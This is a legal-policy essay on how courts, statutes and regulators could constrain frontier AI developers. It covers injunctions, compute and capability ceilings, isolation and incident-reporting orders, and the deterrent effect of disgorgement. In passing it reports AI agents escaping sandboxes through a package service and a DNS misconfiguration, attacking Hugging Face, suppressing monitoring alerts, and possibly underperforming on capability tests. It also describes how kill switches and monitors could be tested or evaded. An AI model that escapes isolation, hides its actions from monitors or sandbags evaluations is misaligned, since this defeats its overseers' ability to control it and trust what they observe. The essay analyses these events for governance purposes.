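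Courts sometimes enforce broadly worded orders. In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), an employer under an order to obey the minimum-wage law invented new ways to underpay its workers. The Supreme Court held it in contempt even though the order had not listed those methods. A similarly broad order against an AI developer would be harder to enforce, mostly because AI safety law lacks the precision of wage law.

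California reaches much the same result through case law. Its courts require enough detail for the defendant to know what is forbidden, but they read the words in context. In *Acuna*, the San Jose gang case, the state's Supreme Court upheld a ban on "annoying" residents because the rest of the order made the meaning clear enough. California also requires proof of contempt beyond a reasonable doubt, which gives plaintiffs a strong reason to draft the order carefully.

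The federal rule makes it harder to order OpenAI to follow its own published safety policy, because a federal judge would have to copy the relevant promises into the order. A state judge would be wise to do the same, since OpenAI can change the policy at any time.

### Three orders that reached AI products

Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced their song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction covering both Claude's answers and its training. The two sides settled the part about Claude's answers with a stipulated agreement, which Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025. Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. It may change the guardrails as long as it does not materially weaken them. If the publishers find lyrics getting through, they can write to Anthropic,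 which must investigate and either explain how it will fix the problem or state that it will not. The publishers can then go back to the judge.

The publishers can check compliance by typing in prompts, as any customer could. The agreement also doesn't need to define a good filter, because its standard is the guardrails Anthropic already had. But to prove that a change had weakened them, the publishers would need a record of how well the old ones worked.

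In March 2025, Judge Lee refused the second part of the request, which would have stopped Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics, mainly because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. She was also concerned that the catalogue they wanted to protect was large and kept growing, which would have made the order hard to enforce.

In the copyright cases brought by the *New York Times* and others, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including ChatGPT conversations that users had asked it to erase. The publishers wanted to search the logs for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to save new logs ended that September by agreement, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In January 2026 Stein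 upheld another order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations.

Wang's order was meant to preserve evidence, not to serve as a remedy, but it changed how OpenAI ran a product with hundreds of millions of users before anyone had proved wrongdoing. Compliance was harder to check than with the lyrics, because an outsider could detect a deleted conversation only by later finding a gap in the records.

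Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI search company, depended on who was acting when the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped for a user. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store, but the injunction was on hold by early April, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Amazon could have monitored its own servers for violations, but they would have been harder to spot if, as Amazon had complained, Comet identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

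The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, the court held that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon, the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the federal and California laws against hacking. The court also thought the ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place that September.

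Developers will cite this decision whenever a customer's agent does something unlawful. It would help OpenAI much less in a case over the Hugging Face attack, because no customer sent those agents.

### Meta's settlement and the suits against OpenAI

The most detailed recent order about software comes from a social media case. Several states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026 over harm to children. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had presided over Musk's case, signed the consent judgment on 26 August. Meta has six months to change its products and will pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026).

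By default, teenagers will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 am. Meta must also hide like counts and mute notifications during school hours. For five years, an independent auditor can examine Meta's data, systems and records, and interview its staff. The auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general and publishes summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

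An auditor can test the time limit with a dummy account and a clock. But the limit won't apply to a 15-year-old who has told Meta she is 19, so its effect depends heavily on the promised age checks. The judgment also forbids Meta from making further false or misleading statements, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). That ban is much closer than the time limit to an order to obey the law, and lawyers could argue for months over whether "safe for teens" is misleading. Meta has until late February 2027 to make the product changes, so it is too early to say whether they work.

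EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the new commitments are an improvement but says most of them closely follow existing obligations. It also notes that about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting matching restrictions and payments. A similar clause could be useful in AI cases because it would give the states a reason to pursue a developer's rivals.

New Mexico had sued Meta separately. In March 2026 a jury found the company liable for endangering children and misleading users, and imposed a $375 million penalty (Leib, 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). The verdict did not require Meta to change anything. The state sought changes such as effective age verification from the judge, in a second phase without a jury. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the multistate terms weaker than New Mexico's.

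On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse it mainly of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states are demanding strong safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026).

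A judge could not enforce "strong safeguards" as written, so the states will have to turn the phrase into specific duties. Counting Florida's, the suits are in nine state courts, and each judge could order a different version of the same product. OpenAI would then have good reason to negotiate one national settlement, as Meta did.

### A ceiling on training computation

A useful duty for a frontier developer has to be one that a court can define, an outsider can measure and the developer can't easily evade. A ceiling on training computation does well on the first two. Developers measure computation in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. A common estimate for a language model multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data and then by six. A model that uses 1 trillion weights for every token, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

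6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, this model is just below it at 9 × 10²⁵. If the developer then spends another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶. That violates the order only if the order counts every stage of training.

A monitor can check the amount of computation a developer reports against chip records. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that reported half that number would have to account for the remaining chip time. Developers already need such figures for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal thresholds for computation to help decide which models it covers.

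A developer could evade a ceiling on computation by having an old, large model write training data for a new one and counting only the computation spent on the new one. The ceiling also becomes less useful over time, because developers can use better methods. If the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a model at the ceiling will match one that would once have needed nine times as much.

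### Keeping test systems off the internet

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the company's own account of how it isolates its models. OpenAI now trains frontier models offline, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what a model can do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts off the whole cluster from the internet. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), includes these details and much of what is publicly known about the incidents behind the measures.

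An order forbidding any route by which a model can send data outside, including through other software, would be better than one forbidding only "connecting test systems to the internet". The narrower order would have missed the routes that OpenAI's agents used. In July they got out through an internal service for fetching software packages, which they also used as a message board. On 20 September another agent exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot.

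The order would also have to cover contractors. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that the Meta model that hacked another company got onto the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured its systems. Under Rule 65(d), an injunction binds a company's agents and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey, but it might not bind a contractor who makes a mistake. The order should therefore also make the developer responsible for keeping its models isolated when contractors run them.

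Isolation is the easiest of these duties for an outsider to test, because the monitor's engineers can try to get a message out. OpenAI already has groups of its strongest models try to do this. If a message gets out, the failure is hard to dispute, although an unsuccessful attempt does not prove that no gap exists.

OpenAI also has a central system for halting its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and does so automatically if the system itself fails. It works from the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on researchers adding an off switch to their own programs. A monitor could test it by ordering a halt to a randomly chosen running job and timing it, then disabling the system in a test cluster to see whether the models stop.

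The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. An order should therefore set a deadline that runs from the first serious alert.

The easiest way for a developer to avoid an isolation order is to stop calling the work a test. Once OpenAI moves a model from research to staff use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. A court could limit this by defining a test system as any model that has not passed a required review, whatever the developer calls it.

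### Reporting incidents

An order to report "serious" incidents would lead to disputes about which incidents are serious. California's frontier AI law, for example, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

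A clearer order would list the events that the developer must report. For example, it might require a report within 72 hours whenever a model sends data outside its sandbox, uses a password nobody gave it or disables monitoring, even if no harm follows.

OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents in September and began a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and a group of OpenAI leaders settles disagreements. This is better than no process, but the company still decides what the public learns.

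An outside monitor can't tell from a developer's reports what the developer failed to report, so it would need the underlying records. The order about ChatGPT logs shows that a court can require a company to keep such records. The monitor could then examine, say, 1,000 randomly chosen alerts and count how many the developer should have reported. The records would have to be stored where the models could not alter them, since OpenAI's agents have managed to suppress alerts.

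A developer could still lower its reported numbers by monitoring less carefully, so a reporting order also needs to set a minimum level of monitoring. OpenAI says it monitors everything its frontier models do in research and in staff use, so it would struggle to argue that such a minimum is impossible to meet.

### Outside review before staff use a model

OpenAI already reviews a model before employees use it for ordinary work. It tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays past coding sessions to see how the model behaves. But the review is internal, and the company's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations, according to OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release, which may be long after staff have started using them.

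A court could order the developer to give an outside reviewer access for 14 days before that first use. Access logs would show whether the developer had waited. OpenAI would have trouble calling such an order extreme, because it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents even earlier, before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run.

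The developer could avoid review by keeping a model in the research stage and using it heavily there. As part of its research, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. That could be riskier than letting 50 employees use a model to fix code. The order should require review when the developer runs more than a certain number of agents, whatever the purpose. It should also state how much the developer may change a model before the model needs another review.

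The reviewer's conclusion is harder to specify. "Safe enough for staff use" is as vague as the standard in *LabMD*. A judge could instead require the reviewer to answer specific questions, such as whether the model escaped from a sandbox in 500 attempts, and let the developer decide whether to use the model. The developer might then go ahead despite a bad report, but the plaintiff would have strong evidence to support a request for a stricter order.

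### Drafting a ceiling on capability

The four nonprofits want a far broader order. Put simply, it would have each developer build "no system more capable than its best on 12 November 2026". Suppose a developer trains a new model and compares it with its best model from that date. The scores here are invented.

| Test | Best model on 12 November | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, one attempt, no tools | 64% | 61% |
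| Coding, ten attempts, with tools | 80% | 87% |
| Biology questions, no tools | 75% | 72% |
| Hacking, $10 of computing per task | 35% | 34% |
| Hacking, $1,000 of computing per task | 48% | 63% |

The plaintiffs would point to the 63%, and the developer to the three tests on which its new model did worse. Both readings of "more capable" would be reasonable, so a judge could not fairly punish the developer for choosing its own reading.

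Other words are just as uncertain. "Best" might mean the best released model or a stronger one the company had kept private. A "system" might be one model or a thousand copies working together, and better tools could make the same model more capable without further training. "Build" is also uncertain because a developer may not know how capable a model is until it has built it.

A more enforceable version might read:

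> 1. The defendant must preserve every model it had on 12 November 2026. The monitor will test them on hacking, AI research, biological weapons knowledge and escape from a sandbox. The highest score on each test is the baseline for that test.
> 2. The monitor will give the same tests to any new or modified model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, counting all earlier versions. Every test will allow the same tools and $1,000 of computing per task. The monitor will test after each tenth of the planned training and before anyone uses the model outside a sandbox.
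> 3. If a model scores more than five percentage points above a baseline, the defendant must stop training it within 24 hours. Nobody may use it except for tests that the monitor requests.
> 4. This order ends on 12 November 2027.

Under this version the new model clearly fails, because its hacking score is 15 points above the baseline. The number of tasks matters, though. If each test had 100 tasks, two equally good models that each solved about half of them would differ by more than five points in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time by chance. With 1,000 tasks, that would happen about once in 80 comparisons.

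The redrafted order gives up much of what the nonprofits wanted. A model could become far better at persuasion or fraud without violating it. A criminal with $100,000 to spend might get results that never appear in a $1,000 test. If the baseline on some test is already 96%, no model can score more than five points higher, so the ceiling has no effect on that test. A model could also exceed the limit between two checks, and the dangerous model would already exist by the time the monitor noticed. The order would keep people from using the model, but someone could still steal it.

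Such an order would also stop some useful models. A model that is 15 points better at hacking is probably also better at finding flaws for hospitals and banks to fix. A judge could allow such uses, but each exception would give the developer another way to keep a stronger model running.

Cheating is perhaps the biggest problem. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to get them wrong, and a model that recognised a test might do badly on purpose. Keeping the questions secret would make the first kind of cheating harder but conflict with the specificity rule, since the developer could not tell in advance whether its model would pass. In 1982 the Ninth Circuit let a judge describe trade secrets in a sealed appendix to an injunction, but the defendant had a copy of the appendix. A reasonable compromise would be to publish sample questions and let the developer request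 a confidential test at any time.

OpenAI has proposed shared limits on capability, with perplexity as one way to judge when a model reaches them, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A monitor could track it throughout training with little extra computation, and a developer would find it hard to evade the limit by raising a model's perplexity without damaging the model. But the result depends on which text the monitor uses, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity. The proposal also doesn't set an exact threshold, and a court could not enforce a limit without one.

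## Statutory and executive powers to stop a model

Under general law, a judge can stop a model only after someone sues, and must apply statutes written for other dangers. Some officials can act without a lawsuit. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models within a day by sending it a letter. California's and New York's frontier AI laws contain no express power to stop a model.

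| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | How fast it acts | What review follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injunction under general law | A judge, at a plaintiff's request | A legal wrong and usually a threat of irreparable harm | A day in an emergency, otherwise months | Appeal |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | A judge, at the attorney general's request | Any breach of the bill's safety duties | The same | Appeal |
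| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, through a court | A missing report, a false statement or a breach of the developer's own framework | Penalties only, after a lawsuit | Appeal |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The attorney general, through a court | Much the same as SB 53 | Penalties only, after a lawsuit | Appeal |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the Act, or a serious risk that an evaluation finds | Unknown, since the Commission has apparently not recalled a model | The EU's courts |
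| US export controls | The Commerce Department | A finding that an export needs a licence for national security | The same day | Very limited |

### How state laws lost their injunctions

In August 2024 California's legislators passed a bill that would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

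The attorney general could have sought an injunction for any violation, even if nobody had been hurt. Because the bill expressly allowed injunctions, he could probably also have relied on California's presumption that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant. That would have made an injunction fairly easy to get against a developer that had no way to shut its model down. The presumption would have helped less in a dispute over whether a risk was unreasonable, because he would still have had to show that he would probably win on that point.

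Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, the transparency act that the AI companies will probably cite against the nonprofits. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can recover. It allows injunctions and private suits only for safety staff whose employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger, so a judge could use this clause to reinstate a researcher but not to stop the release she had warned about.

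New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally let the attorney general seek injunctions and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the Act closer to California's, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) now caps the penalties at $1 million and $3 million, creates no private right to sue and does not mention injunctions.

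These penalties are tiny for a frontier developer. A $1 million penalty is less than one day's revenue from a model that brings in $400 million a year. SB 1047 would have set its main penalty at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation, where the developer had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, a first violation would have carried a penalty of up to $50 million.

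An injunction may still be possible under older laws, including the UCL, which covers breaches of other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use the UCL to sue over breaches of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law. SB 53 reserves only the civil penalties to the attorney general, so he could probably use the UCL to make a developer follow its own safety framework. Private plaintiffs who had lost money could also try. New York's attorney general can seek an injunction against repeated illegality in business under a separate statute, but a developer would argue that legislators removed the injunction clause from the RAISE Act on purpose. In both states, the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

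### Europe's recall power

The European Commission gained much stronger powers on 2 August 2026, when the EU AI Act's enforcement rules for general-purpose models took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The corrective measures include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it from the market and recalling it from users. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

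A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. Under the AI Act, the developer therefore has to persuade a judge before the model can start again, whereas under general law the plaintiff has to persuade a judge to stop it.

The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model by early December 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Enforcement was still at an early stage in mid-October (Euronews, 2026,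 *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The power is also better suited to released products than to experimental models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. OpenAI's experimental models were at that stage when they attacked Hugging Face, so the Commission might not have been able to recall them.

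### The letter of 12 June

In a letter received on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from accessing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

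The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It adds that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. No independent party resolved the disagreement before the models went offline.

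Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The legal difficulty is that people who chat with a model receive its answers, not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology under the export rules. The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy much of the model's ability through distillation. Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

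Commerce eased the order on 26 June. Its letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and Anthropic restored the models the next day.

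No court appears to have ruled on the order while it was in force. Legion, which makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued on 23 June and called its loss of Fable "immediate, irreparable and existential" (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). The models were available again eight days later. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue something narrower, for example that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

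Export law is also poorly suited to most of the dangers AI poses. A developer that could check its users' nationality could have kept offering Fable to Americans, however dangerous the model was. A company that trains a model in the United States with only American staff exports nothing. One critic, quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, said that these laws were not "a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should ask Congress for that authority.

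The order nevertheless gave other developers a reason to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary framework for government review of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* likewise regards the June letter as the mandatory approval that the executive order had ruled out. The framework was still unpublished in October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Protect Democracy has sued for information about it, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering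 the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

### Whether a court could have been as quick

California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and by early December no court had ordered OpenAI to do anything about the attack. The Commerce Department took one evening to act against Anthropic. It could act that quickly largely because it did not have to publish its evidence, hear Anthropic's answer or convince anyone outside the government.

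Courts can also act quickly in an emergency. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order without first hearing the defendant, and in federal court it lasts up to 14 days unless extended. In March 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A federal judge in Wisconsin issued a restraining order the next day and a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar material.

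The judge in the *Progressive* case could act that fast partly because the Atomic Energy Act restricted the information and expressly allowed injunctions. No American statute does this for dangerous AI models. If one did, the government could stop a release almost as quickly as Commerce did in June, and a judge would test its evidence within weeks.

### A voluntary accord and two proposals

On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, so it gives no official a new legal power to stop a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).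 Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors will apply. The accord could still matter in court, because a company that falsely and publicly claimed to have an independent auditor would give a state attorney general an easy deception case.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. In June he proposed letting the government block the release of a model that outside testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a plan under which the government could also block risky training, evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in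 *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

Sacks has a point about motive, since leading companies can afford evaluators more easily than new ones. But a power to block training would fill a gap, because a recall comes after the dangerous model exists. Compliance with the waiting period would be easy to check once Congress had defined "much stronger", though that term is as hard to define in a statute as in an injunction.

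Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. A flat ban would leave a judge little room to weigh costs and benefits, as the snail darter case showed, and would give plaintiffs like the four nonprofits the specific law they now lack.

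The Center for American Progress prefers giving the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. This would keep most of the speed of the June letter and remove much of its secrecy.

### Could federal law end the state suits?

Congress can preempt state law, but the president can't do so by announcing a policy. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", but the government still has to persuade a court that a particular law is invalid. The administration has also asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI development. DWT considers SB 53 and the RAISE Act likely targets. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress does not appear to have passed a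 general preemption law since.

The California suits rely on general laws about nuisance and unfair competition, so a federal ban on state "AI laws" might not affect them, though much would depend on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that had burst in his artery. Congress had barred states from adding "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that this ruled out ordinary negligence claims as well as state regulations. A federal law that barred state requirements for frontier models could end the nuisance claim against OpenAI in the same way.

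Federal approval without such a clause protects a company much less. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and the Supreme Court let her sue over the warning label even though federal regulators had approved it. OpenAI would have an even harder time arguing that an unpublished, voluntary review of its models overrides a state court. If Congress preempts state law, the deception claims are the most likely to survive, because lawmakers often leave states free to punish false advertising. A state order capping capability would be the easiest to attack, because it would set national policy on AI development.

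### Should judges wait?

The best precedent for courts waiting for regulators to act is *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Several states had asked a federal judge to limit five power companies' carbon emissions as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the federal claim because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency authority over those emissions, even though the agency had not yet set limits. Justice Ginsburg added that an expert agency was better equipped for the task than individual judges, who cannot commission studies or invite public comment. The Court did not decide whether the states could sue under state law.

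Recent history in the states also supports waiting. A judge who capped a model's capability now would go much further than California or New York has been willing to authorise.

On the other side, no federal agency has authority over AI comparable to what the Environmental Protection Agency has over emissions, so the main reason for the 2011 decision does not apply. Legislators also wrote California's nuisance and unfair competition statutes broadly so that courts could deal with new kinds of harm. A judge who stops a developer's agents from breaking into other companies' computers is applying those statutes in a fairly ordinary way.

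Legislatures and voters can also correct a court that goes too far. Congress exempted the Tellico Dam after the Supreme Court halted it to protect the snail darter, and California's voters exempted Uber and Lyft after a court ordered them to stop classifying drivers as contractors. AI developers have the money and motive to seek similar relief, whereas people who each face a small risk from AI would struggle to get a legislature to overturn a judge's refusal to issue an injunction. That is a good argument for granting injunctions in doubtful cases, but it depends on quick correction. Congress took 15 months to exempt the dam, and a developer that lost that much time could fall several models behind its rivals.

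## Whether these remedies deter

The prospect of a court order deters a company only if the company expects to lose by breaking the law. Disgorgement alone rarely achieves that, because regulators and plaintiffs miss some violations and the company keeps the gains from those. An injunction can be a much stronger deterrent, mainly because of the delay it causes, but the companies that would lose most from a delay aren't always the ones taking the greatest risks.

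### The gain a company keeps

Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking the law, and *p* is the probability that a court makes it pay. If the court orders disgorgement of the whole gain, the company can still expect a profit of

*G* − *pG* = (1 − *p*)*G*

If a company gains $500 million and has a 20% chance of having to give it up, its expected profit is $400 million. To reduce that to zero, the court would have to order the company to pay *G* / *p*, which is $2.5 billion, or five times the gain. The court could do this by adding a penalty of (1 − *p*)*G* / *p*, or $2 billion, to the $500 million of disgorgement.

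A court of equity traditionally can't order the extra $2 billion. The English Chancellor made people give up what they could not keep in good conscience, and left punishment to the common-law courts, where a defendant had a jury. In *Livingston v. Woodworth* (1854), the US Supreme Court let a patent owner take the profits that infringers had actually made, but not the larger profits they could have made by working harder, because that would have been a penalty. The net-profit limit in *Liu* continues this tradition. The extra money therefore has to come from civil penalties allowed by statute, and in federal court the company could usually demand a jury trial first. Even with penalties, California's attorney general may not recover a multiple of OpenAI's gain, because the court must take the penalties into account when it sets the disgorgement.

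Regulators have occasionally obtained penalties several times a company's unjust gains. The FTC's 2012 penalty against Google was more than five times the company's gains, according to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019). A penalty of that size would deter a company that thought it had at least a one-in-five chance of having to pay it.

However, a fixed multiple would discourage companies from reporting their own violations. Twitter disclosed in October 2019 that it had misused users' personal information, as the FTC's chair later noted. If a court had multiplied Twitter's gain by five on the theory that such misuse usually stays hidden, other companies would have learned not to disclose theirs. OpenAI was itself the source of the figure of more than 80 losses of control in the California complaint. A court that wants more admissions like that should save large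 multiples for violations that companies conceal.

### Small mistakes in measuring the gain

Disgorgement can fail even when the company is certain to pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, compared liability equal to the victim's harm with liability equal to the wrongdoer's gain. If courts held every careless person liable and measured both amounts perfectly, either rule would deter careless acts that do society more harm than good.

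When courts make mistakes, disgorgement and liability based on harm have very different effects. Suppose someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act and expects the court to estimate the gain at $950. Under disgorgement, that person expects to come out $50 ahead whether the victims lose $2,000 or $200,000. If liability were based on harm, the act would be profitable only if the court underestimated a $200,000 loss by more than 99%.

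Polinsky and Shavell compared liability based on gain with liability based on harm in an imaginary population of a million people, whose possible gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. If only people whose gain exceeded the harm they would cause acted, society would be $16.665 million better off. They then assumed that the court could misjudge each figure by up to $1 and that people knew the mistake in advance. Liability based on gain lost 32% of the benefit, while liability based on harm lost less than 1%. When the court could misjudge the harm by up to $25, the losses were 35% and 4%, respectively.

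The 32% figure holds only if people will break the law for any profit, however small. A real company that expected to keep $50 of a $1,000 gain would probably decide that $50 was not worth the legal fees and bad publicity. The paper suggests adding an amount to the gain to cover likely underestimates.

For an AI developer, the underestimate could be much larger than 5%. The hypothetical developer with $200 million of wrongful revenue made a profit of zero, $10 million or $100 million, depending on which costs the court subtracted. If the true profit was $100 million and the court found $10 million, the developer would keep $90 million, and a small surcharge would not deter it.

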